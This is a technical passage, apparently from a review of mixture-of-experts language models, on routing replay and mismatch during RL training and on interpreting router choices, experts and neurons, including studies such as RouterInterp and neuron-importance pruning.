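The experiments only partly fit this account. In Ma and colleagues' tests, R3 worked well even with eight updates per batch. In Jin and colleagues' asynchronous run, R3 avoided the collapse of plain GRPO, but accuracy declined late in training. Zheng and colleagues conclude from many experiments on a 30-billion-parameter MoE that a basic algorithm with a correction for the probability ratio is most stable with one update per batch. With several updates, they found that training needed both clipping and replay.

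Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, report that replay restricted exploration and reduced performance, and that freezing the router made the model less adaptable. Their alternative, RSPO, gives less weight to tokens whose router probabilities have changed. For example, a token keeps about two-thirds of its weight if the probabilities of its previously selected experts change by a factor of 1.5 on average. RSPO averaged 77.1 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 76.4 for GSPO, 71.5 for GRPO and 74.2 for the model before this training. The 0.7-point lead over GSPO is too small to be strong evidence that RSPO is better.

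The results conflict most on TIS. With one update per batch, R3 beat TIS by 5.6 points in one of Ma and colleagues' settings, but TIS beat R3 by 5.5 in Jin and colleagues' table. A likely reason is that Jin and colleagues generated answers in 8-bit arithmetic and trained in 16-bit. Replay makes generation and training use the same experts, but the experts' outputs still differ because of the lower precision, and only TIS corrects for the resulting gap in probabilities. Jin and colleagues did not test R3 together with TIS, so their results don't show that RDC is better than replay when both have this correction.

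R3 is a sensible default when training makes only a few updates on each batch, because it adds little overhead and prevented collapse in varied settings. With many updates per batch or long delays, a developer should compare two options, TIS with drift filtering and TIS with replay.

### ZAYA1-8B's higher learning rates

ZAYA1-8B, a reasoning model from the American company Zyphra, has 8.4 billion total and 0.76 billion active parameters. Each layer selects one of 16 experts and has no shared expert, so a changed route replaces the layer's entire expert output.

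*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes replay as the most important MoE-specific change for stable reinforcement learning. Replay made it possible to use high learning rates that had been unstable. A higher learning rate can help a model learn more from the same number of answers, which take a lot of compute to generate. However, the evidence is the developers' own experience, not a controlled comparison of learning rates with and without replay. In normal operation, the training system was at most two updates ahead of the generating system, which would have limited the bias from old routes.

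Besides replay, the team used 32-bit arithmetic in both systems for a few sensitive operations, including the router's softmax and the final calculation of token scores. Without these changes, the mismatch caused the size of the gradient to spike. With both remedies, the KL divergence between the systems was 0.00013.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

A developer can find the cause by comparing token probabilities in the two systems, first with identical parameters and then after some updates:

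1. Load the same parameters into both systems. Generate a test set of answers, and record the probability and selected experts for every token. Zyphra used 128 questions with 16 answers each.
2. Run the same tokens through the training system with its own routing, without updating the model.
3. Run them again with the recorded routes.
4. Make the usual updates for one batch. Run the test answers through the training system again with its own routing, and compare the results with step 2.

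Plotting one system's probabilities against the other's puts tokens that match on a diagonal line. Two numbers summarise the scatter. Ma and colleagues estimate the KL divergence by averaging this quantity over all tokens:

$$r - 1 - \ln r$$

Here r is the training system's probability divided by the generating system's. A ratio of 1.01 contributes 0.00005, while the ratio of 1.43 from the earlier example contributes 0.072, over a thousand times as much. The other number is the share of tokens whose probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. This share is easier to interpret and counts only the worst cases.

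| Comparison | What the developer sees | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 with steps 2 and 3 | Wide scatter in step 2 that narrows in step 3 | Rounding changes the routes | R3 |
| Step 1 with step 3 | Wide scatter even with the same experts | Numerical differences outside the routing | Matching precision, or TIS |
| Step 1 with steps 2 and 3 | Large errors on most tokens, with or without replay | Different parameters or input tokens in the two systems | Checking the transfer between systems |
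| Step 2 with step 4 | Close agreement before the updates, but wide scatter and many changed experts after them | Genuine change in the model | Fewer updates per batch, GSPO or drift filtering |
| All steps | Close agreement, but rewards stop rising | Questions that are too easy or too hard, or errors in the checker | Checking the questions and scores |

Step 4 has to use the training system's own routing even if the run uses replay. Replay reuses the recorded expert choices, so the probabilities can agree closely even when the current router would choose very different experts.

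The developer should repeat the test during training because the mismatch can grow. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs without replay, more than 10 per cent of tokens differed by over a factor of two after step 60, when the run collapsed. With R3, the share stayed below 0.01 per cent. Milder faults are easier to miss. Washbourne and colleagues found that these usually showed up as slow learning, plateaus or instability at high learning rates rather than immediate collapse.

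## Reading the router's choices

The routes that developers record for reinforcement learning might also help explain how a model works. If one expert processed only French and another only chemistry, an outsider could use the record to follow what the model was doing. Findings differ on how specialized the experts in real models are.

### Why studies disagree about specialists

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, tested whether the experts in Mixtral 8x7B specialise by subject. They counted how often each expert in the first, middle and last layers ran on text from each source in the Pile, a large collection of text with labelled sources. The proportions were nearly the same for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of synthetic mathematics problems. Syntax had a clearer effect, and indentation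 in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers.

*OpenMoE* (2024), a study of open models with 32 experts per layer, found that routes depended mainly on the token's identity. The ending "ed" went to the same few experts whatever word it belonged to. Expert 21 ran more often on code and mathematics, apparently because of particular tokens rather than the subjects themselves. The tokens it processed most often included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both. The routes also settled early in training and hardly changed when the share of code in the data fell from 52 to 20 per cent.

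*OLMoE*, by contrast, reports high specialisation in a model with 64 experts per layer. Later studies have found experts that run more often on particular languages, and others that a developer can remove with little effect on code generation. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 mostly sends words that suggest doubt about the current approach, such as "wait" and "probably", to a small set of experts.

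Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. The OpenMoE paper also tested DeepSeekMoE, which routed by token identity as OpenMoE did, and Mixtral, which did not. The paper suggests that Mistral may have built Mixtral's experts from copies of a dense model, in which case the experts started out alike. Each of Mixtral's eight experts also has to process about a quarter of all tokens, which makes it hard for any of them to specialize narrowly.

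How well a token's identity predicts its experts also depends on the layer. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested predictions from token identity alone in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI that selects 4 of 32 experts per layer. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of predicted selections that are right) and recall (the share of actual selections that were predicted) and have a maximum of 1. Token identity scored 0.47 in layer 4, 0.30 in layer 12 and 0.37 in layer 20. In layer 11 of OLMoE it scored 0.56.

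The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. An expert that processes 20 per cent of French tokens is above average in OLMoE, where even use would give each expert 12.5 per cent, but below average in Mixtral, where it would give each 25 per cent. Conclusions also depend on whether a study describes typical experts or extreme ones. When Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b with 10 million tokens from 16 sources, most experts received each source roughly in proportion to its share of the text. A few received a much higher proportion of code or scientific papers, so one study could report little specialisation and another strong specialisation in the same model, and both could be accurate.

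*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that experts must process different inputs, or they would become duplicates and waste parameters. It adds that the way inputs are divided among experts need not match human categories. A test that starts with labels such as "biology" could therefore miss the categories the router uses.

### Explaining routes with learned features

RouterInterp gets its categories from the model instead. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's vector x as a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

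$$z = \operatorname{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

TopK keeps only the largest entries. Training adjusts the matrices W and vectors b to bring the rebuilt vector close to x. Each entry of z is called a feature and ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as words for injuries. The autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b have 131,072 features, with about 64 or 128 active for each token.

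Lasy and colleagues first checked that the features can predict routes. A simple classifier that used the active features scored 0.73 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b and 0.74 in layer 11 of OLMoE, well above the scores from token identity. The method depends on the quality of the autoencoder. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the rebuilt vectors were least accurate, the classifier scored 0.44, and one that used the largest entries of the original vector did better.

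RouterInterp then turns the features into a written description of each expert:

1. It calculates the expert's margin, which is the expert's router score minus the score it needs to enter the top k. If the score is 1.8 and the cut-off is 1.5, the margin is 0.3. A feature that adds 0.5 to the margin is decisive here, because without it the router would choose another expert. The method keeps the 45 features that contribute most when the router selects the expert, compared with when it doesn't.
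2. For each of these features, it collects passages in which the feature is active. In some of them the expert ran, and in others it did not.
3. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, compares the two groups and describes when the expert runs.
4. A second language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the description and tries to identify the passages in which the expert ran. For each expert there are 100 new passages, and the expert ran in 15 of them.

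The table gives the average F1 score from the last step. Answering "yes" to every passage would score 0.26.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Description from passages where the expert's output is largest | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

RouterInterp is the best of the three, but its descriptions are far from complete. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47 and recall 0.64, so the second model would find about 10 of the 15 passages and wrongly pick about 11 others. The second model's judgements are a reasonable substitute for human ones, since they matched those of human raters on 86 per cent of 150 examples, while two human raters agreed with each other on 81 per cent.

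### Experts with several unrelated specialties

Many of the descriptions combine unrelated things. Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b processes words for bruises and other injuries, code and mathematical notation, the ends of brand names, and the names of electronic components such as diodes. Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialisation, meaning that the expert specialises in several narrow categories instead of one broad subject.

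To measure how common this is, they took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had one subject, all 20 should fall into one group. If its features were random, they would cover 16.6 groups on average. The actual averages were 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, so the features are more closely related than random ones but still cover many topics. A broad subject such as medicine could cover several groups, so the result is stronger evidence against narrow specialists than against broad ones.

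The researchers suggest two causes but didn't train models to test them. Categories that rarely occur together, such as bruises and diodes, can share an expert with little interference. Balancing the load over only a few texts at a time may also split subjects among experts, as in the earlier example of the code and the poem.

Superposed specialisation is compatible with the studies that found language or coding experts, because an expert can run unusually often on Spanish while most of the tokens it processes are something else. The same caution applies to the R1 result, because it shows which experts process expressions of doubt but not what else they process.

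### Following a token through several layers

A single layer's choice of top expert contains little information, since with 32 experts it can distinguish at most 32 kinds of token. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) instead studies the path, the sequence of top-scoring experts across layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons follow visibly different paths depending on whether they mark a data type in Python, introduce a list or separate hours from minutes.

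To find what determines these paths, they split each layer's vector h into two parts at right angles to each other:

$$h = h^{\text{vis}} + h^{\text{blind}}, \qquad R\,h^{\text{blind}} = 0$$

The router multiplies the vector by its matrix R to get the scores, so the blind part, which R maps to zero, has no effect on them. For example, if a vector has three entries and the rows for two experts are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the third entry does not affect the route. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a width of 2,048 and 128 experts per layer, so the blind part has at least 1,920 dimensions in each layer, though the selected experts still process the whole vector.

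In all six models that Ye and colleagues tested, the blind part contained most of the information about language, token identity and position, especially in the middle layers. This fits the RouterInterp result that token identity predicted gpt-oss-20b's routes least well in layer 12.

The visible part also changes from layer to layer. A classifier that used it predicted the current layer's top expert about 99 per cent of the time but the next layer's only about 35 per cent. The second figure is well above the 1 to 3 per cent expected from a random guess among 32 to 128 experts, so Ye and colleagues overstate the case when they call it almost no information. Still, successive layers seem to sort tokens differently, so several coarse choices together could identify something specific.

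They tested this on 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens, which they grouped by path through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages. They report thousands of similarly coherent groups and conclude that paths are monosemantic even though experts are not.

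Some coherence is to be expected, because nine layers of 32 experts allow 35 trillion possible paths, and tokens that share one exactly are likely to be similar in many ways. Ye and colleagues also grouped tokens directly by their vectors, using the visible part, the blind part or the whole vector. In each case, at least 95 per cent of the groups passed an automatic check for interpretability.

The groups differed in how their tokens were similar. Ten tokens from a group based on the blind part were mostly repeats of one token, with an average of 1.1 distinct tokens. Groups based on the visible part averaged 4.3 distinct tokens. The better-supported conclusion is that the visible part, which the router uses, brings together different words with a similar function.

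### How the router's weights relate to the experts

Routes record where tokens went, but not what the experts did with them. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show that the two are connected through training. Let r_i be the router's row for expert i, and w_{i,k} a row of one of the matrices that the expert applies to its input. If a token with vector x goes to that expert, the gradients of the loss L are

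$$\nabla_{r_i} L = \gamma_i\, x, \qquad \nabla_{w_{i,k}} L = \delta_{i,k}\, x$$

where γ and δ are single numbers. Both gradients point along x, with different sizes and possibly opposite signs. Without a balancing loss, neither row gets a gradient from tokens that go elsewhere. The router's row and the expert's input weights therefore both build up from the same tokens.

In the trained models OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, experts responded more strongly to tokens that the router had scored higher. In OLMoE, Ahrac and colleagues also removed the component along the router's row from the selected experts' inputs, while keeping the selection and output weights fixed. In 15 of the 16 layers, this raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing other directions taken from the same experts' weights typically did. The experts therefore use the information that the router uses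 to select them.

If a router's row is mostly a summary of past tokens, a simple average should work in its place. Ahrac and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model whose router compared each token with a running average of the vectors each expert had received. Its training perplexity was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for an ordinary learned router with bias-based balancing. The average did worst on rare tokens and tokens near the boundary between experts. A high router score therefore means, roughly, that the token resembles others that went to that expert, but it doesn't show what they have in common.

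The balancing method affects how distinct the experts' rows are. An auxiliary loss sends a gradient to every row for every token, which can pull the rows towards one another. In two otherwise similar models, the average cosine similarity between rows ranged across layers from 0.57 to 0.63 with an auxiliary loss and from 0.13 to 0.32 with bias-based balancing. The model with the auxiliary loss also had a z-loss, which affects every row too, so the auxiliary loss may not be the only cause. Routes may be harder to interpret in a model with more similar rows.

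### Testing the claim that expert 12 handles French

Suppose someone claims that expert 12 in layer 20 of a model handles French. The layer has 64 experts and selects 8 for each token. All the counts in this example are invented.

The first step is to compare expert usage with a baseline. Translations of the same talks are good text for this because they keep the subject constant, and the OpenMoE study used such a collection. The example here has ten languages with 20,000 tokens each.

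| Text | Tokens | Tokens that expert 12 processes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 20,000 | 6,000 | 30% |
| Spanish | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25% |
| Eight other languages | 160,000 | 14,000 | 8.75% |
| All | 200,000 | 25,000 | 12.5% |

Expert 12 runs 2.4 times as often on French as on the whole collection. But only 24 per cent of the tokens it processes (6,000 of 25,000) are French, and it runs almost as often on Spanish, so calling it a French expert already looks too narrow.

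The tester next holds token identity fixed by comparing tokens that occur in both languages. French text contains different tokens from English, so the router might be choosing expert 12 for certain word-pieces rather than for French, as OpenMoE's router did with expert 21.

| Token | Expert 12's share in French | Expert 12's share in English |
|---|---|---|
| comma | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |
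| "on" | 240 of 800 (30%) | 72 of 800 (9%) |
| "table" | 60 of 200 (30%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |

The result for the comma hardly differs between the two languages, so expert 12 doesn't respond to everything in a French text. A tester could use a classifier to separate such generic tokens from those typical of a language, as Falke and colleagues did. "On" is a pronoun in French and a preposition in English, so grammar could explain its result. "Table" is the best evidence because it has the same meaning in both languages and only the context differs. Context can change routes a great deal. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found that, in a small model with 1,024 experts per layer, 86 per cent of the experts used for "bank" differed between a passage about a river and one about finance.

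The third step is to repeat the comparison on unseen text, because whichever of the 64 experts is used most often on French will look strong partly by chance. The new text should come from other sources, such as novels and news reports. If the expert's shares there are, for example, 27 per cent for French and 9 per cent for English, the preference holds up.

The tester should calculate the margin of error from differences between documents, not between tokens. In the middle layer of Mixtral, Jiang and colleagues found that the router gave consecutive tokens the same top expert 24 to 28 per cent of the time, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected by chance. A thousand tokens from one document are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand independent observations.

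In the last step, the tester blocks expert 12, so the router selects the expert with the next-highest score instead. The tester then measures how much the loss rises. For comparison, the tester separately blocks five other experts that process a similar share of French tokens.

| Expert blocked | Rise in loss on French | On Spanish | On English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 12 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
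| Average of the five others | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Blocking expert 12 raises the loss on French three times as much as blocking a comparable expert does, and it raises the loss on Spanish nearly as much as on French. This supports a revised claim that expert 12 contributes to processing both languages, which together make up 44 per cent of its tokens in this collection. If the loss had barely risen, the tester could not have concluded that expert 12 does nothing for French, because the expert that replaced it might have learned the same things.

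### What an overseer can learn from routing records

In the invented example, an overseer who knew only that expert 12 had processed a token could raise their estimate of the probability that it was French from 10 to 24 per cent. Combining layers gives more information. In gpt-oss-20b, the routers choose 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, so their choices give at most about 363 bits per token. That is under 1 per cent of the 46,080 bits in a single layer's vector, which has 2,880 numbers of 16 bits each.

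Routing records are therefore most useful for finding passages that the model processes in a similar or unusual way, which can help an overseer decide which ones to examine more closely. The records must all be produced with the same software to be comparable, because differences in rounding alone can change which experts the router chooses.

Routing records can't show what the model computed. Two tokens with the same route can differ in the part of the vector that the router doesn't use, and the experts will then produce different outputs. Attention and any shared experts also process every token, but the records don't include that processing. The hash-based routes in DeepSeek-V4's first three layers provide no information beyond the text. So if an expert associated with chemistry didn't run, an overseer can't infer that the model did no reasoning about chemistry.

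## Finding out what experts and their neurons compute

Routing records show which experts ran, but each expert is itself a network with many parts. The smallest parts that interpretability researchers usually study are neurons, the intermediate values an expert calculates between its input and its output. The expert multiplies each neuron's output vector by that neuron's activation, then adds the results to produce its output. Each expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 3,072 neurons, so a layer has about 1.18 million, and each token uses 21,504 of them.

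Many neurons in dense models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one recognisable thing, so an interpreter cannot simply label them one at a time. The usual explanation is superposition.

### Packing more features than neurons

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons. For example, a network with two neurons can represent three features by giving them the directions (1, 0), (-0.5, 0.87) and (-0.5, -0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, the neurons hold (1, 0). Taking the dot product of this with each direction gives readings of 1, -0.5 and -0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, so the network recovers the right answer. When the first two features are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and -1, so each feature appears at half strength because the two interfere.

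This works well as long as the features rarely occur together. But someone examining the first neuron sees it change with all three.

Sparse routing might reduce superposition for two reasons. Features interfere only if they share an expert, so a router that separates them prevents the interference. Dedicating a neuron to a rare feature also wastes less computation, because an MoE runs that neuron only when the router selects its expert, whereas a dense network runs it on every token. However, routing could increase superposition if an expert receives many unrelated kinds of token.

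### Toy models with known features

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the idea on small autoencoders, which compress a list of numbers and then rebuild it. Each input had 100 artificial features, each either zero or a random number between 0 and 1. The dense model compressed them into 20 dimensions. Three MoE models split the same number of parameters among 4, 10 or 20 experts, of which 1, 2 or 5 ran.

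Because the researchers had created the features, they could measure directly how each model stored them. The squared length of a feature's direction is about 1 if the model fully represents the feature and 0 if it ignores it. The researchers added up these squared lengths and divided by the number of dimensions. The example above, with three features in two dimensions, would score 1.5, and any score over 1 means superposition. The dense model scored highest, and the score fell as the number of experts rose.

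However, superposition was useful to the dense model, whose reconstruction loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower than the MoE models'. The gap narrowed with more experts. The dense model also used all 20 dimensions for each input, while the MoE models used only 4 or 5.

The trend among the three MoE models is less certain than their difference from the dense one. The MoE score weights each expert by its use and then divides by the number of active experts. The paper describes the weights as average output weights, which add up to 1 however many experts are active. If the software used those weights, the division alone would halve the score of the model with two active experts and cut the score of the model with five to a fifth. The four-expert model has only one active expert, so the division doesn't change its score and can't explain its advantage over the dense model.

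Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" in a narrower sense than usual, for features that don't interfere with each other, even if no single neuron matches them. Two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, -0.71) don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features. The experiment used synthetic, independent inputs and models without attention, so it shows that routing can reduce superposition, but not that it does so in language models.

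### Probing neurons in language models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the effect in 12 language models. They used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from a few neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron probably tracks the concept closely. They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech, pieces of LaTeX (a typesetting language), programming code and kinds of text, using 5,000 tokens for each.

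MoE models did better than dense models of similar active size, and their lead was largest when the classifier could use only one neuron. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about seven times as many active parameters. Sparser MoE models did better than Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts for each token.

The comparison favours MoE models for reasons unrelated to superposition. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer of a dense model but the best single expert of an MoE, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts. They also tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it. If the 5,000 tokens were spread evenly, each expert in that model would receive about 312, 78 of them in the test set. The highest of thousands of scores on such small samples is likely to be partly luck, unless the best expert is chosen using separate tokens. Sparser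 models have more experts and fewer tokens per expert, so the same problem could produce part of the trend with sparsity.

The router has also partly sorted the tokens before they reach an expert. If 90 per cent of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, a classifier that labels every token as an example has an F1 score of 0.95.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a different test, which checked whether neurons responded most strongly to particular two-word phrases. In dense models almost none did, but in the MoE model Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons matched 20.1 per cent of the phrases. That model has 90,112 routed neurons in each layer, so the improvement may come from having many neurons rather than from the routing itself, though the result is useful for interpreting the model in either case.

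### Describing and testing whole experts

If an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it related tokens, the whole expert might have a describable job. To find it, Herbst and colleagues collected the 20 passages in which each expert had the largest effect at some token, measured as

$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert$$

This is the length of the expert's output multiplied by its output weight. It is a better guide than the weight alone because an expert can run and still produce almost nothing. The language model Gemini 3 Flash then wrote a one-sentence description from the passages and from the next tokens that the expert's output favoured. In a separate step, the model used the description to distinguish ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts were active.

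Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for answering "yes" every time. Many of the tasks were narrow. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform specific tasks rather than covering broad subjects or simply responding to particular tokens.

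This looks hard to reconcile with the RouterInterp study, where descriptions of OLMoE's experts based on their largest outputs scored only 0.305. Part of the gap arises because only 15 in 100 passages in RouterInterp's test were positive. A description that correctly classifies 80 per cent of both positive and negative passages has an F1 score of 0.8 when half the passages are positive, but 0.55 at RouterInterp's share. The rest of the gap may come from describing an expert only by its largest outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski found this pattern in the neurons of a dense model, which were about as easy to interpret as learned features at their highest activations but clearly harder across their full range.

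Herbst and colleagues also checked whether the experts affected the output as described. They generated 20 short texts for each of 30 OLMoE experts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run at the second "the" and raise the score of "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the target word's score. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so an expert can reach the top eight largely by being selected. The cases where it ranked first are better evidence. On texts written for other experts, the expert was inactive 80 per cent of the time, close to the 87.5 per cent expected by chance.

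The researchers call this causal attribution, but they calculated each expert's direct contribution without switching any expert off. The result therefore leaves out any effect an expert has through later layers.

### Important neurons across expert boundaries

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored individual neurons instead. Their importance score for neuron j in expert e is

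$$I_{e,j} = \lVert w_{e,j} \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(g_e(t)\, a_{e,j}(t)\big)^2}$$

Here a is the neuron's activation on token t, g is the expert's output weight for that token (zero if the expert didn't run), and w is the neuron's output vector. The score multiplies each activation by the expert's weight, adds up the squares over all tokens, takes the square root, and multiplies by the length of the output vector. For example, if a neuron has activations of 2 and 1 on two tokens, with expert weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and an output vector of length 0.5, the products are 1.46 and 0.27. Their squares add up to 2.20, whose square root is 1.48, so the score is 0.5 × 1.48 = 0.74.

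The researchers applied the score to nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each group and layer, they selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons twice, using a separate set of documents each time. Two random selections of this size would overlap by about 6 per cent.

| Model | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Share of selected neurons in the tenth of experts with the most |
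|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 20% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66% | 19% | 74% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 69% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | 58% | 15% | 42% |
| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 64% |

The last column shows that the important neurons are concentrated in a minority of experts. Part of the overlap within a domain therefore comes from using the same experts twice, but not all of it does. If each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B had contributed as many neurons as it did, but chosen at random, the overlap would have been 38 per cent.

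Vocabulary explains only part of the difference between the two kinds of overlap. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurement using only the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in every set of text, the difference was still 74 to 91 per cent of its original size. The same token therefore relies on different neurons in different contexts.

The experts that hold these neurons have mixed uses. The researchers looked at neurons selected for only one of the nine groups and found the experts in which that group was over-represented. These experts made up 13 to 23 per cent of all experts but held 66 to 83 per cent of the single-group neurons. The router sent them more text from their own group than from others, by 4 to 26 percentage points, but they still processed other kinds of text. This fits the superposed specialisation in the RouterInterp study.

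The groups called "domains" also differ in format. Neurons selected for ordinary text overlapped by only 35 per cent on average with those selected for multiple-choice questions on the same topic, so a set labelled "Chinese" may partly reflect the demands of exam questions.

### Removing the important neurons

To see whether the models needed these neurons, Zhou and colleagues switched off the top 10 per cent for one group in every layer and tested the model on matching tasks. The table gives scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the neurons switched off were those selected on ordinary text.

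| Benchmark | Original | 10% removed at random | Least important 10% removed | Top 10% for the matching group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 87.2 | 84.1 | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.4 | 0.0 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 83.4 | 80.9 | 83.0 | 29.7 |
| HellaSwag (everyday sense) | 77.6 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 34.4 |

The pattern was similar in the other models. With the code neurons removed, no model scored above 0.4 per cent on either coding benchmark. Removing the same number of neurons at random did far less damage, so the number removed can't explain the low scores.

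These results establish that the neurons are necessary, but not that they are specific to a domain. The researchers tested each damaged model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons they had removed. The removed sets included neurons that matter for several groups, so removing the code neurons might also have ruined the model's mathematics or Chinese. A score of zero on code is particularly hard to interpret, because any damage that stops the model from writing coherent text would produce it. Testing every damaged model on every benchmark would show whether the damage is limited to one domain.

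### How the neurons change during training

The importance scores also show when this organisation forms. Zhou and colleagues ranked OLMoE's neurons at successive checkpoints in pretraining and measured the correlation between consecutive rankings, with 1 meaning no change. The typical correlation was 0.939 for neurons and 0.990 for whole experts, which are scored by summing their neurons' scores. In OpenMoE the figures were 0.842 and 0.916. The small changes accumulated over OLMoE's pretraining, and the correlation between the neuron rankings at the first and last checkpoints was only 0.337.

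A sum over about a thousand neurons is steadier than its parts, because random changes partly cancel. But the changes were not only noise. The researchers found 240 cases in OLMoE where at most 5 per cent of the routing load moved between experts while the neuron ranking changed noticeably, and 209 of these recurred on separate text.

Rankings changed much less after pretraining. The largest of these later changes came during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers, and the stages after that left the rankings almost unchanged. Researchers should therefore map the neurons again after fine-tuning, even if the routing records look the same. A stable ranking doesn't guarantee stable behaviour, because a small change in an important neuron can affect what the model does without changing the neuron's rank.

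### Pruning as a test of the neuron scores

If the scores identify the neurons a model depends on, a developer should be able to delete the low-scoring ones. Zhou and colleagues tried this with two rules for combining a neuron's scores from eleven groups of text. One rule adds the scores. The other converts each score to a share of its group's total and uses the neuron's highest share, so that a neuron vital to just one group is kept.

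With three-quarters of the routed neurons kept, the sum rule preserved 91 to 98 per cent of the six models' original performance. With half kept, it preserved 61 to 88 per cent, and the models needed 36 to 43 per cent less memory. They processed prompts 17 to 39 per cent faster but generated text at about the same speed.

Pruning caused some severe losses that these averages don't show. At half size, Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on the coding benchmark MBPP fell from 88 to 4. It rose to 66.8 when the neurons were chosen using five groups of ordinary text, without the multiple-choice questions. Which abilities survive pruning depends on the calibration text, so anyone who relies on a pruned copy needs to test it separately.

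Deleting whole experts sometimes worked better than deleting individual neurons. On Qwen3-30B-A3B at half size, REAP, which removes whole experts, averaged 60.8 over eleven tasks, while the two neuron rules averaged 52.7 and 40.2. But on GLM-4.7-Flash with three-quarters kept, the share rule averaged 71.9 and REAP 69.0. If experts were arbitrary groups of unrelated neurons, removing whole experts should usually do more damage than removing neurons selected one by one.

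### Whether the expert is a sound unit of explanation

The main practical reason to explain whole experts is that there are few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts and 4.7 million expert neurons, so a small team could review every expert's description but not every neuron's. An expert is also a real component of the computation, since the router runs or skips it as a whole. The descriptions by Herbst and colleagues are better than guesswork. Neurons specific to a domain also cluster in experts that receive more of that domain's text.

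However, the RouterInterp results suggest that a typical expert has several unrelated specialties. Zhou and colleagues found important neurons for different domains inside the same experts, and the importance of those neurons changed while the experts' total importance hardly did. A description of a whole expert can therefore be accurate for its strongest outputs and still miss most of what the expert does. An auditor who switched off an expert labelled "chemistry" might remove other abilities too, and would not remove any chemistry abilities in other experts.

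Looking at whole experts helps researchers decide where to look in a model and which parts to switch off, but a description of a whole expert is a poor final explanation unless it holds up in tests on ordinary inputs, including those that produce only weak responses. Descriptions of very narrow experts may pass such tests. Sparser models may have more of these experts, but the evidence for this is weak.

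### Dictionaries that follow the router

Sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features to reconstruct a vector, are one way to separate features that share neurons. Circuit tracing usually uses a related tool, the transcoder, whose dictionary predicts a layer's output from its input. In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers must also choose where to apply the dictionary. If they apply it after the experts' outputs have been added together, they can't separate each expert's contribution. A single dictionary for all the separate outputs doesn't account for which expert produced each one.

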